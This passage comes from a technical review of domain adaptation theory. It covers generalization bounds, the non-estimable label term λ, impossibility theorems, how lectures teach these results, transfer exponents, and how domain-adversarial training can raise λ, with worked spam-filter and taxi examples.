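The bound requires losses that change gradually with the input, which excludes the abrupt jumps of threshold rules. As in the 2010 bound, only λ reflects a change in the labels. Redko and colleagues mention one attempt to influence λ, a penalty that discourages moving source examples with different labels to the same target example. The penalty uses only source labels, so it cannot detect such a change.

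The survey says the Wasserstein distance gives tighter bounds, but the taxi rides are a counterexample. When source rides are all 5 kilometres long and target rides are 1 or 9, each ride must change by 4 kilometres, so $W_1$ is 4 kilometres. At 4 minutes per kilometre, the Wasserstein bound adds 16 minutes, while the discrepancy is zero. The Wasserstein bound adds more because it covers every function with a limited slope, including many that are not losses between rules in H.

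Estimating the distance can also take an enormous amount of data. In the theorem Redko and colleagues state, the guarantee holds only when each sample contains at least $N_0\,\delta^{-(d'+2)}$ inputs, where $d'$ is larger than the number of input dimensions and $N_0$ is an unspecified constant. For ten dimensions and $\delta = 0.05$, that is more than $4 \times 10^{15}$ times $N_0$. In the survey's summary, they praise the distance for being easy to compute, which concerns the running time on a given sample, not the sample size required.

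Redko and colleagues give a similar bound, which also contains λ, for the maximum mean discrepancy. This discrepancy compares the average positions of the two domains after mapping the inputs into a space with more dimensions, much as kernel mean matching does. An algorithm can estimate the square of the discrepancy in time proportional to the sample size.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian theory deals with a weighted set of rules instead of a single rule. Before seeing the data, the designer gives each rule in H a weight, and these weights form the prior. The learner then chooses new weights, called the posterior. The bounds limit the average error of a rule drawn at random according to the posterior, and the weighted majority vote of the rules has at most twice that error. The penalty for complexity depends on how far the posterior is from the prior. If the prior gives equal weight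 to 1,000 rules and the learner puts all the weight on one of them, the penalty is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, divided by the number of examples.

When two committee members disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error is therefore half the probability that two random members disagree plus the probability that both are wrong, and only the second term involves labels.

Germain and colleagues used this in two bounds, from 2013 and 2016. The earlier one resembles the 2010 bound, with averages over pairs of rules in place of the worst pair. The later one has a different form. In its simplest version it reads

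$$\text{average target error} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_T + \beta_\infty\, e_S + \eta$$

where $d_T$ is the probability that two members disagree on a target input and $e_S$ is the probability that both are wrong on a source input. The factor $\beta_\infty$ is the largest ratio of target to source probability among labelled inputs that occur in the source. The term $\eta$ covers labelled target inputs that never occur in the source. It is their total probability multiplied by the highest error that any rule in H makes on them.

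The two users who disagree about newsletters illustrate the terms. Suppose the committee consists of cutoffs of three, four, five and six promotional words, with equal weights. None of them misclassifies any office mail, so $e_S$ is zero. At home, 30 percent of the mail is newsletters, split equally between those with three, four and five promotional words. The members disagree about some of these, and half the disagreement is 0.06. For either user, some cutoff misclassifies every newsletter, so $\eta$ is 0.3. The bound is thus 0.36, and the actual average error is 0.15 for both users.

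The disagreement $d_T$ can serve as a warning because it requires no labels. But a committee that gives all its weight to a cutoff of six has zero disagreement, and it misclassifies every newsletter for one of the two users. The term $\eta$ is still 0.3 in that case.

The bound still requires target labels, because $\eta$ depends on inputs together with their labels. If the cat and dog labels are swapped, no labelled target picture occurs in the source, so $\eta$ is 1, although someone who saw only the pictures would think it was 0.

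### Bounds that depend on the algorithm

The bounds so far hold for every rule in H, or for every committee, no matter how the learner found it. The last family of bounds in the survey uses properties of the learning algorithm.

Mansour and Schain divide the inputs into regions and consider algorithms whose loss varies little among examples with the same label in the same region. They also assume a limit $s$ on how far the label probabilities in each region can change. If a label has probability $p$ in the source, its probability in the target must lie between $(1-s)\,p$ and $p + s\,(1-p)$. Suppose 10 percent of the office messages in some region are spam and $s = 0.2$. Then between 8 and 28 percent of the private messages in that region are spam, so a filter that passes them all is wrong on at most 28 percent of them.

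The bound adds up these worst cases, weighted by the share of target inputs in each region. If a region contains no source examples with a particular label, the loss for that label gets its maximum value, so gaps in the source data make the bound worse, as they should. The value of $s$ is an assumption that the learner has to supply. (The survey writes λ for it, although it has nothing to do with the joint error.)

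In hypothesis transfer learning, the source data are no longer available. The learner has only a finished source model and a small labelled target sample. For a linear model with source weights $w_0$, one method chooses the new weights $w$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + c\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the source model. If the source model predicts 2 minutes per kilometre and target rides of 1 kilometre take 3 minutes, the method gives 2.5 minutes per kilometre for $c = 1$ and about 2.9 for $c = 0.1$.

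Kuzborskij and Orabona bounded the difference between the new model's target error and its leave-one-out error. To compute the leave-one-out error, the learner leaves out each target example in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the missing one. In the simplest version of the theorem, for a given penalty, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_T(h_{\text{src}})/m}$, where $h_{\text{src}}$ is the source model. A source model with four times the target error needs about four times as many target labels for the same bound. The bound contains neither a distance between the domains nor λ, because the learner can test directly on the labelled target sample whether the source model is useful.

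### The table of non-estimable terms

The most instructive part of the survey is a table near the beginning that compares all these bounds. Its last column marks whether each bound contains a non-estimable term. Of the 24 rows, 16 have a plus and 7 have a minus. The remaining cell, for a bound on fine-tuning neural networks, is blank.

Redko and colleagues explain later that the non-estimable term reflects how hard the problem is from the outset and that it "usually requires at least some target labeled data to be quantified". They do not go through the seven exceptions together, but the later sections show what each of them requires instead:

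| Bounds marked as having no non-estimable term | Rows | What they require instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis transfer | 3 | Labelled target examples |
| Combinations of several source models | 2 | The same labels in all domains, and sources that cover the target inputs |
| Robust algorithms | 1 | A known limit on how far the label probabilities change |
| Integral probability metric on inputs and labels together | 1 | Target labels, to compute the distance |

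The bounds for several sources are the most interesting because they come closest to a guarantee without target labels. The simpler bound assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources and that the learner has a good model for each source. Averaging these models can fail badly. Suppose one mailbox receives only spam and its filter flags everything, while another receives only legitimate mail and its filter passes everything. Each filter makes no mistakes on its own mailbox. If a new mailbox receives equal amounts of both kinds of mail, averaging the filters gives every message a spam score of 1/2, which is off by 1/2 each time. The better method weights the filters separately for each message, giving more weight to the filter whose mailbox is more likely to receive that message. If no message occurs in both of the old mailboxes, this method makes no mistakes.

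In the second result, the target need not be a mixture. If the combined source model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss never exceeds $M$, the bound is

$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; (\varepsilon\, d_\alpha)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\, M^{1/\alpha}$$

where $d_\alpha$ measures how much more probable inputs are in the target than in the source. As $\alpha$ grows, $d_\alpha$ approaches the largest such ratio and the bound approaches $\varepsilon$ times that ratio, which is the weight-ratio inequality from 2012. It becomes infinite if some target inputs never occur in the source. It also presupposes covariate shift: for the swapped cat and dog pictures $d_\alpha$ is 1, so a perfect source model would get a bound of zero despite a target error of 1.

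The minus in this row also needs qualification, since an estimate that is possible in principle may be infeasible in practice. Redko and colleagues themselves conclude from Ben-David and Urner's theorem that approximating the weight ratio usefully requires prohibitively large samples.

The minus for the integral probability metric is misleading. That bound uses the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the whole distance is non-estimable. Redko and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it makes the bound "quite uninformative in practice". When they rewrite the bound with the discrepancy between inputs, a separate term for the difference in labels reappears.

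None of the seven exceptions therefore provides a guarantee from source labels and unlabelled target data alone, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems. A student can work this out from the survey, but one who reads only the table might think that better mathematics has removed the problem in almost a third of the cases.

The column is still relevant. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) also notes that many of the theoretical guarantees contain λ. It concludes that newer, "local" versions of the discrepancy are impossible to estimate in standard domain adaptation, so algorithms for that setting cannot use the bounds that contain them.

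### How the survey teaches impossibility

Redko and colleagues end their account of the first bounds by asking how much data a learner needs to adapt, whether it needs target labels, and what can go wrong even with strong prior knowledge. They answer these questions in the next section, which is devoted to the impossibility theorems. A second table lists seven results, five of them impossibility results, with the assumptions behind each and the kind of target data the learner receives.

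This is a good place for the impossibility theorems, because readers learn the limits before they meet the many variations on the first bound. ISTE, the book's other publisher, gives the same order, but Elsevier's table of contents puts impossibility second to last, after all the guarantees, so a reader who stops halfway would miss it.

The survey also states both 2010 theorems in full and works through the interleaved points and the reweighting tasks. But in its summary of the section, it claims that solving an adaptation problem "requires two independent conditions to be fulfilled", a small divergence and a small λ. This is a misreading that the theorems' titles make easy. The nearest-neighbour guarantee in the same section does not require a small divergence.

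Redko and colleagues also say that the results provide conditions that "need to be verified" before adaptation. They probably mean "satisfied", because elsewhere they write that a function "verifies" a mathematical condition. In ordinary English, the phrase suggests that someone can check all the conditions, including the one on λ.

A few slips could seriously mislead a student who has only the survey:

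- After the second theorem, Redko and colleagues write that neither covariate shift with a small λ nor a small divergence with a small λ is enough. The second pair should be covariate shift and a small divergence. A small divergence and a small λ *are* enough together, as they say themselves in the next sentence.
- The figure of the interleaved points swaps the source and the target, so anyone who checks the all-0 rule against it will find that the rule is wrong about the source and right about the target, the opposite of what the text describes.
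- An earlier figure shows source and target samples that a classifier separates perfectly, and the text gives their divergence as zero. Zero is the classifier's error, which corresponds to the maximum divergence of 2. The caption mentions that the numbers are classifier errors, but a reader who skips it will learn the scale backwards.

In the survey's conclusion, Redko and colleagues return to the non-estimable term, λ. They call determining it in advance an important open problem and note that researchers often assume it is small. They know of only one study, which some of them co-wrote, with a method for estimating it consistently, and the method needs a few labelled target examples. The other open problems they name are domains with different classes or different kinds of input, and learning from very few examples of a class.

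The conclusion does not mention safety or verification. The word "deployed" occurs once, in a definition of domain adaptation. Redko and colleagues present λ as something for theorists to characterise. They do not discuss how a developer who has no target labels for estimating λ should decide whether to release a model.

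## Statistics and learning theory lectures

Lecturers usually have only an hour or two for this material, so they have to choose which bounds to teach. Lecturers with a theoretical aim differ most in how they explain the label term and in whether they show students a case where adaptation is impossible.

### The bounds and their label terms

Mehryar Mohri, one of the inventors of the discrepancy distance, teaches it in an advanced machine learning course at New York University. The slides are undated but cite work from 2024. In them, Mohri proves a stronger version of the 2009 bound:

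$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \min_{g,\,g' \in H}\Bigl\{\epsilon_S(h,g) + \mathrm{disc}_L + \epsilon_T(g') + \min\bigl[\epsilon_S(g,g'),\,\epsilon_T(g,g')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The proof takes one slide and relies on the triangle inequality, like the proof of the 2010 bound. In the 2009 bound, $g$ and $g'$ had to be the best source rule and the best target rule, which sometimes made it much worse than the 2010 bound. The new bound allows any two rules in H and is never worse than either older bound. In the earlier example with alternating target labels, the new bound is 0.26, the same as the 2010 bound, while the 2009 bound is 0.74.

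The improvement comes from heavier use of target labels, which are needed to find the best pair of rules. If both $g$ and $g'$ equal $h$, the right-hand side is the target error of $h$ plus the discrepancy, so the bound for the best pair never exceeds the true target error by more than the discrepancy. When the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the bound equals the target error, which is what the learner wanted to know.

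Mohri also considers the case where some rule in H gives the correct target labels. The errors of any rule on source and target inputs then differ by at most the discrepancy, if both are measured against the target labels. The version by Redko and colleagues omits this condition. The six interleaved points per domain are a counterexample to Mohri's claim that the older bounds are always worse in this case. For the all-0 rule, Mohri's inequality gives 7/6 and the 2010 bound gives 1.

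Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of a one-day course at a statistics symposium, prove three bounds, based on total variation, the HΔH-divergence and the discrepancy. They rewrite each one to start from the lowest target error in H and add whatever keeps the learner from reaching it. With the HΔH-divergence, the result is

$$\epsilon_T(\hat{h}) \;\le\; \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + 2\,\epsilon_S(h_T^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}$$

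where $\hat{h}$ makes the fewest mistakes on $m$ source examples, $h_T^*$ is the best target rule in H, $d$ is the VC dimension and $C$ is a constant. Feng and Tian call this a trade-off with "no free lunch". A larger class may contain a better target rule, but it needs more examples and can increase the divergence. (The phrase is also the name of a well-known impossibility theorem about learning in general, which is not what they mean here.)

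The lecture replaces λ with twice the source error of the best target rule. This term is easier to picture, since it depends on how well the ideal home filter would have worked at the office. Feng and Tian attribute it to changes in both labels and inputs, because it can be large even under covariate shift. As a drawback, they point out that if the two domains are identical and the best rule has an error of 0.1, the total variation bound gives 0.1 plus the sampling term, while the other two bounds give 0.3.

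At New York University, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lecture 9 — Domain Adaptation*, state the bound in one line, without proof. Their version uses a distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, which nobody can compute without target labels. They also say that a small λ "essentially" means that each input has similar label probabilities in both domains. But λ can be large even when these probabilities are identical, as covariate shift requires. For the interleaved points, it is 5/6. More usefully, they warn that methods for making source and target features look alike can make λ "explode".

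Ben-David avoids this confusion in his 2012 slides, although he too omits the proof. He describes λ as an H-dependent discrepancy between the labels, and contrasts it with covariate shift, an "absolute" assumption that does not refer to any class of rules.

Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, a talk from about 2019, states none of these bounds. He grants that transfer is easy when the two distributions are close, but denies that it must be hard when they are far apart. Assuming covariate shift, he asks instead how much source data there is near a typical target input. For every target input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to 1, the source probability of a ball around $x$ must satisfy

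$$P_S(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C\,r^{\gamma}\,P_T(B(x,r))$$

Suppose source inputs are uniform on a square and target inputs are uniform on a line across it. The line has source probability zero, so reweighting would need infinite weights. But a small disc of radius $r$ centred on the line has a source probability proportional to $r^2$ and a target probability proportional to $r$, so $\gamma = 1$. Every target input has source examples nearby, and these help predict its label if similar inputs have similar label probabilities.

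Kpotufe gives the fastest possible rate at which the error can fall under such smoothness assumptions. For the line in the square, with label probabilities that change at most in proportion to distance, $m$ labelled source examples reduce the error about as much as $m^{3/4}$ labelled target examples, ignoring constants. A million source examples would then help about as much as 32,000 target examples.

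Kpotufe also reports that unlabelled target data can improve this rate only by a constant factor, whereas Ben-David's slides include cases where such data are necessary. The two results are compatible because Kpotufe allows the learner to return any rule, while one of Ben-David's cases requires a rule from a simple class.

### How much room impossibility gets

Mohri's slides mention the 2010 impossibility theorems once, in a list of related work, as "a few negative examples of adaptation". About fifteen of the roughly seventy slides describe an algorithm that reweights the source sample to minimise the discrepancy. Mohri reports that it outperforms other algorithms in experiments. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks for this algorithm, one where it removes all target error and one where it makes every target prediction wrong.

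Mohri's guarantee for the algorithm allows for such failures. It contains a term that measures how closely a single function in H can match both the source labels on the source sample and the target labels on the target sample. In the task where reweighting fails, no threshold rule matches both. But the term depends on target labels, and a student who has seen only successful experiments has little reason to worry about it.

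Lei and colleagues cover impossibility in one sentence, calling the problem "ill-defined/impossible" without an assumption connecting the two domains. They then list three possible assumptions, beginning with covariate shift. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift alone is not enough, but a student could easily conclude from the list that any one of the three is.

Ben-David gives his own theorems only one line, as evidence that guarantees for reweighting need their assumptions. He spends more time on the later result about sample sizes, but exaggerates it on one slide, where he writes that without a smoothness assumption every algorithm needs samples "of the order of the full domain size". The theorem on a later slide gives the square root of that size, which for $10^{12}$ possible inputs is about a million examples rather than a trillion.

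Feng and Tian are the most thorough, with a separate part on "hardness results". They recall their bound, ask whether its last two terms are necessary, and answer with both 2010 theorems. In their first example for the second theorem, the two domains are identical, the label changes at 1/2, and H contains only the rule that labels everything 1, which has an error of 1/2. The example is weak because the theorem lets a learner return rules outside H, and such a learner could find the correct threshold from the source sample. Feng and Tian themselves ask for a more "beautiful" example, in which H contains a good target rule, and go on to the interleaved points. They give two labellings of these points that no algorithm can tell apart, which is the main idea of the proof.

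Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, balance this with cases where source data alone are enough. Suppose that, in both domains, a taxi ride takes a fixed boarding time plus a fixed number of minutes per kilometre, with some random noise. A learner can estimate the two numbers from short rides and predict long ones, even if the source contains no long rides. The source rides must vary in length, because a learner cannot separate boarding time from driving time if every ride is exactly 5 kilometres. The formula must also be correct for long rides, which the short ones cannot confirm. Feng and Tian describe weights that would have to be infinite as "not fixable in general".

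Limits on what any learner can achieve are central to Kpotufe's talk, although Kpotufe does not mention the 2010 theorems. The rate for the line in the square is one such limit, even for learners that know both input distributions exactly. As $\gamma$ grows, source examples become less useful, until only target labels help.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS/ECE/STAT-861* (2025), a course on the theoretical foundations of machine learning, has chapters on lower bounds, nonparametric methods, statistical learning theory, bandits and online learning, but none on domain adaptation. Furnari's *Deep Domain Adaptation* (2026) covers unsupervised adaptation, but as part of a deep learning course.

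| Lecturer | Bound stated | Proof | Explanation of the label term | Room for impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri | Discrepancy bound | Yes | Errors and disagreements of two rules in H | One line |
| Lei and colleagues | 2010 bound | No | Similar label probabilities | One sentence, no theorem |
| Feng and Tian | Three bounds | Yes | Source error of the best target rule | Eight slides, with both theorems |
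| Kpotufe | Best possible rate | Outline | None, because of covariate shift | Limits on all learners, but not the 2010 theorems |
| Ben-David | 2010 bound | No | Label discrepancy relative to H | One line on 2010, several slides on sample sizes |

### The transfer exponent

Feng and Tian end *Lecture 2* with two objections to the divergences they have just taught. A divergence can be large even when transfer is easy, and it is the same from source to target as from target to source. Both objections come from Hanneke and Kpotufe, who presented an alternative at a conference in 2019.

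Let the excess error of a rule be the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest error in H. Write $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ for the excess source error and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ for the excess target error. A number $\rho > 0$ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant $C$ such that every rule $h$ in H satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \;\le\; C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h)$$

A smaller $\rho$ means easier transfer. If $\rho = 1$, the excess target error is at most proportional to the excess source error. This holds in the earlier example with source inputs uniform on $[0, 2]$ and target inputs uniform on $[0, 1]$, where $C = 2$. If $\rho = 2$, a learner may have to cut its excess source error by a factor of 100 to cut its excess target error by a factor of 10.

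Hanneke and Kpotufe show the asymmetry with threshold rules. In a version with simple numbers, the true threshold is 0 and target inputs are uniform on $[-1, 1]$. Source inputs have the same distribution below 0, but above 0 their density is $x$, so they become rarer towards the threshold. A threshold at $t > 0$ then has a target error of $t/2$ and a source error of $t^2/2$. At $t = 0.1$, these are 0.05 and 0.005. The smallest possible exponent is 2, because the source has few examples just above the true threshold, where the learner needs them to locate it. With the domains swapped, the exponent is 1, but half the HΔH-divergence is still 0.125.

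The exponent also depends on the labels. In the newsletter example, cutoffs of three and six both have a source error of zero, but for either user, one of them has a target error of 0.3. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so no finite $\rho$ and $C$ can satisfy it. The same happens if the cat and dog labels are swapped. We therefore can't know that the exponent is finite without knowing something about the target labels.

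Feng and Tian explain that the exponent does not contradict the hardness results from earlier in the lecture, because a bound can be the best possible in the worst case and still be loose for a particular pair of domains. This explanation avoids the misreading of "necessary" in the survey by Redko and colleagues.

### The rate, and what target labels buy

With $m_S$ labelled source examples and $m_T$ labelled target examples, Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that achieves, up to constants and logarithms,

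$$\mathcal{E}_T(\hat{h}) \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{m_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\; \left(\frac{d}{m_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}$$

The noise parameters $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$, one for each domain, lie between 0 and 1. Each equals 1 if some rule in H makes no mistakes in that domain, and 0 in the hardest case. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove a nearly matching lower bound when $\rho \ge 1$, the noise parameters are below 1 and the class has VC dimension at least 9, so no method can do much better on all such problems.

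Suppose that $d = 100$, $\rho = 2$ and there is no noise. A million source examples give an excess target error of about $\sqrt{100/1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$. About 10,000 target examples give the same error, since $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$. With fewer than 10,000 target examples, the source sample determines the rate. With 40,000, the target sample alone gives an error of 0.0025, and a learner without target labels would need 16 million source examples to match it.

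The formula contains a minimum, so a learner that ignored the less useful sample would achieve the best possible rate, but identifying that sample is difficult. Testing both candidate rules on held-out target examples is too imprecise, because the test has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m_T}$. With 400 held-out examples this is 0.05, which can hide the advantage of an excellent source rule.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's method keeps every rule that does nearly as well as the best one on the labelled target sample, then chooses the one with the fewest mistakes on the source sample. It needs no estimate of $\rho$ or the noise. Because the target sample limits the choice of rules, the learner does about as well as with target data alone even if the source is misleading.

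Feng and Tian teach a similar safeguard for the 2010 weighted mixture of source and target mistakes. They use the labelled target sample to estimate the divergence and λ, with an error of about $\sqrt{d/m_T}$. If the sum of the two estimates is small compared with that error, the learner combines the source and target samples. Otherwise, it uses only the target sample. With $d = 10$ and 1,000 target examples, the cutoff is about 0.1 times a constant. The learner does no worse than with target data alone, up to a constant factor, even though it cannot measure λ precisely.

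Labels also cost money. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure for buying them when the learner already has plenty of unlabelled target inputs. It spends equal amounts on source and target examples and doubles the budget each round. It stops when the target sample is large enough, or when all rules that fit the source sample well assign nearly the same labels to the target inputs. The total cost is close to that of reaching the desired error with only source or only target examples, whichever is cheaper. For a target error of 0.01 in the example above, this means 10,000 target examples or a million source examples. If a target label costs $1, buying source examples is cheaper overall at half a cent each, but not at two cents.

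The newsletter example shows why the stopping test is useful. The cutoffs that fit the office mail give conflicting labels to the newsletters, so the procedure keeps requesting target labels. When the cat and dog labels are swapped, however, the rules that fit the source all give the same wrong labels to the target pictures. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the best source rule is also the best target rule.

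### Work since 2019

An exponent below 1 means that source examples are more useful than target examples, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This can happen when the source has unusually many inputs near the true boundary. With $\rho = 1/2$, $d = 100$ and no noise, 1,000 source examples are as useful as 10,000 target examples. Ordinary distances can't represent this, because even a distance of zero means only that the source is as good as the target.

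Researchers have also tried to improve analyses based on divergences. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) calculates the discrepancy over a restricted set of rules, so that bad rules no longer inflate it. This distance changes when the domains are swapped, and the paper extends it to super-transfer. *Best-Effort Adaptation* also uses a local discrepancy and compares its benefits to those Hanneke and Kpotufe describe.

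*Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) considers a learner that must choose among several hypothesis classes, each with its own transfer exponent. It proves that without knowing these exponents, no procedure can always match the rate achieved by using them to choose the best class.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, qualify their earlier finding that one of the two samples is always dispensable. They replace the exponent with a function, the weak modulus of transfer:

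$$M(e) = \sup\,\{\,\mathcal{E}_T(h) : h \in H,\; \mathcal{E}_S(h) \le e\,\}$$

$M(e)$ is the worst excess target error of any rule whose excess source error is at most $e$. A transfer exponent $\rho$ implies that $M(e) \le (Ce)^{1/\rho}$. If the source sample allows an excess source error of $e_S$ and the target sample an excess target error of $e_T$, the best guarantee in terms of $M$ is $\min\{e_T, M(e_S)\}$, which again amounts to ignoring one sample.

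A learner can sometimes do much better by using both. In the earlier example of classifying mail by sender or by topic, suppose each rule in H applies a cutoff to either a sender score or a topic score. Both scores can classify the office mail perfectly, but the sender score is no better than chance on private mail. $M(e_S)$ is then about 1/2, however much office mail there is. Twenty labelled private messages are enough to rule out the sender score but leave an error of perhaps 5 percent in the topic cutoff. If the topic scores are distributed similarly in both mailboxes, 100,000 office messages can then determine that cutoff almost exactly.

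The strong modulus accounts for this by taking the worst case only over rules that the target sample has not eliminated. Hanneke and Kpotufe work out exactly when it gives a better rate than the weak modulus. The rate can improve in problems with misleading features, such as the sender score, but not in linear regression with squared loss or any other problem with a convex loss and a convex class (one that contains all weighted averages of its members).

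Several common methods do not always achieve these rates. Pooling the two samples can fail when the labels are noisy. Fine-tuning, which trains on the source and then adjusts the model on the target, can fail when the two domains have different best rules. The method from 2019 always achieves the weaker rate but not the stronger one. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a new procedure achieves both without being given the relationship between the domains. The procedure is mostly of theoretical interest so far, though for linear regression with squared loss it leads to problems that a computer can solve efficiently.

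They consider the strong modulus impractical to estimate, so the procedure has to learn from target labels which rules to discard. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) groups the transfer exponent and the weak modulus with the older discrepancies because each is a fixed property of the source and target. But unlike the HΔH-divergence, the exponent and the modulus depend on target labels.

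## Deep learning lectures that turn the bound into a training method

A neural network learns its features from the raw input, so a designer can train it to produce features with similar distributions in the source and target domains. If the distributions are the same, the features form a domain-invariant representation. Many deep learning courses present this training as a direct application of the 2010 bound, because it aims to reduce the divergence term in the bound.

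### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known method of this kind is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin and colleagues, 2015) describe a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers called features. A label classifier uses the features to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or target domain.

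For a spam filter, one training step goes as follows:

1. The extractor computes features for some labelled office messages and some unlabelled private ones.
2. The label classifier predicts which office messages are spam. Its label loss is a smooth measure of its mistakes.
3. The domain classifier guesses which mailbox each message came from, which gives a domain loss. This requires no spam labels.
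4. The training program adjusts the label classifier to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
5. It adjusts the extractor to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.

DANN carries out the last step with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. Training normally computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The reversal layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative constant on the way back.

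Suppose the label loss has a slope of 0.2 and the domain loss a slope of 0.5 for one number in the extractor. With a constant of −1, the combined slope is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so a step size of 0.1 raises the number by 0.03. This increases the domain loss by about 0.015 and the label loss by about 0.006. A constant closer to zero would give the label loss more influence.

Each part of the procedure corresponds to a term of the bound, except that nothing corresponds to λ:

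| Term of the bound | What training does about it |
|---|---|
| Source error | The extractor and the label classifier lower the label loss |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | The domain classifier estimates it, and the reversed gradient lowers it |
| λ | Nothing |

The label loss is necessary because an extractor can easily align the domains without producing useful features. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give the example of an extractor that maps every input to the same point. This makes the two domains indistinguishable, but no classifier can use the features to tell the classes apart.

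DANN can work well in practice. In one common benchmark, the source is handwritten digits from MNIST and the target is the same kind of digits laid over random photographs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reports that earlier methods reached a target accuracy of more than 55 percent with source data alone, more than 80 percent when unlabelled target data was added, and more than 95 percent with target labels.

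### How alignment can raise λ

There are two ways to apply the bound to such a network. The first takes the raw messages as inputs, and H contains every rule the whole network could compute. The divergence and λ are then fixed, so training can only change the source error. The second takes the features as inputs, and H contains only the rules the label classifier could compute from them. Training can then lower the divergence, but it also changes λ.

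Johansson and colleagues prove that moving from raw inputs to features can increase λ but never reduce it. Once the extractor is fixed, every rule must treat inputs with the same features alike. The network can therefore compute fewer rules than before, and a smaller class of rules cannot have a larger divergence or a smaller λ.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how bad this can get. Source inputs are uniform on $[-1, 0]$ and have label 1 above $-1/2$. Target inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$ and have label 1 below $3/2$. The rule that labels an input 1 if it lies between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0.

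Now suppose the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on $[0, 1]$, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But the labels now conflict across the interval, because source features have label 1 above 1/2 and target features have label 1 below it. For example, the source input −0.8, with label 0, and the target input 1.2, with label 1, both map to 0.2. Every label classifier is therefore wrong about each feature in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong.

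| | Raw inputs | Aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| Source error after training | 0 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 1 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound on target error | 1 | 1 |
| Actual target error | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |

The first column assumes that H contains the rules that label an interval 1 and everything else 0. The bound is 1 in both columns, so alignment has not improved it. Alignment has only moved the problem from a term that the developer can estimate to one that requires target labels. It has also made the result worse. Without alignment, any interval that fits the source starts at $-1/2$, ends at or above 0, and mislabels at most half of the target.

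Covariate shift holds in this example because the two domains share no inputs. Ganin and Lempitsky wrote that under covariate shift, similar feature distributions would give the same accuracy in both domains. This is true only if covariate shift holds for the features as well as the inputs.

### Different label frequencies

One might object that the example is contrived, since a real network would hardly learn such an unfortunate extractor. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a more general result for domains with different label frequencies. Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the distributions of the true labels in the two domains, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ the distributions of the features. For any rule $h$ that uses these features,

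$$\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

If the features have the same distribution in both mailboxes, the filter flags the same share of mail in both. Suppose that 20 percent of office mail and 60 percent of private mail is spam. A filter that makes no errors on office mail flags 20 percent of it, and therefore also 20 percent of private mail. It then misses at least two thirds of the private spam, so its target error is at least 0.4. In general, a filter that flags a share $q$ of the mail has a source error of at least $|q - 0.2|$ and a target error of at least $|q - 0.6|$, and these add up to at least 0.4.

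The theorem gives only about 0.06 for the same numbers, so its bound is far from the best possible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can be loose. In their example with the two intervals, half of the labels in each domain are 1, so the theorem gives 0 although the errors add up to 1.

They tested the idea with DANN on three collections of digit images: MNIST, USPS (digits from American mail) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Digit frequencies differ across the three collections. They converted all images to grayscale at 16 by 16 pixels and used the same small network throughout. In all four tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

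This fits the theorem but does not show that different label frequencies are the cause. House numbers also look different from handwritten digits, and a network that trains for too long on the source may get worse on the target for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues saw similar curves with datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. They conclude that when label frequencies are very different, better alignment and lower source error "will only increase the target error". That claim is too strong, because the theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors, and an untrained network can be far above it. In their own experiment, target accuracy improved during the first iterations.

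### Support and invertibility

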